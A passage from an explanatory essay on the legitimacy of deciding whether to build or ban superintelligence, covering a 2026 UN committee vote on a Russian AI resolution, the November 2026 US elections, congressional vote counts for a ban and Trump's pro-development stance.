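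Many governments already object to being left out. On 24 November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution stresses the need to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI, and calls for developing countries to have more access to it (Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026)). Brazil, India and China voted for it (72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026)). Together with Russia, they have nearly 40% of the world's people. The vote suggests that a ban designed in Washington would meet wide resistance, though Russia may have its own reasons for proposing the resolution.

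A ban would at least be easier to reverse than losing control of a superintelligence. It would be fairer if it also bound the countries that imposed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire them, and many of the others still resent this. A ban that let a few governments continue developing superintelligence in secret laboratories would deserve the same complaint.

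Waiting for everyone to agree would in effect favor building, because companies would continue in the meantime. Since neither building nor banning can have everyone's consent, it matters more how many people have a say in the decision and whether they could correct it later. By that standard, a temporary halt that most countries had helped design would be more legitimate than a company's decision to build or a permanent ban by two or three governments.

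### Whether any society has chosen

A society makes a real choice about superintelligence when its people know the options, a body with authority over the builders picks one, and the builders have to comply. The American elections of November 2026 came closest to a public vote on AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed local measures to restrict data centres, more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's count and about 33 out of 45 by Landes's. These measures bind builders, but Landes writes that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A company blocked in one county can also try another.

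The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But in early December, lawmakers still had no consensus on what a law should contain, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to start again. Overriding a Trump veto of a ban would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

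Trump has made the clearest decision of any national leader so far, which is to go ahead. He told the General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using the word to mean AI in general. An elected president has the authority to set such a policy, but AI was a minor issue when Americans elected him in 2024, and 67% of adults now disapprove of how he handles it. Neither chamber of Congress has voted on whether anyone may build a superintelligence, so in the United States the companies still decide this themselves.
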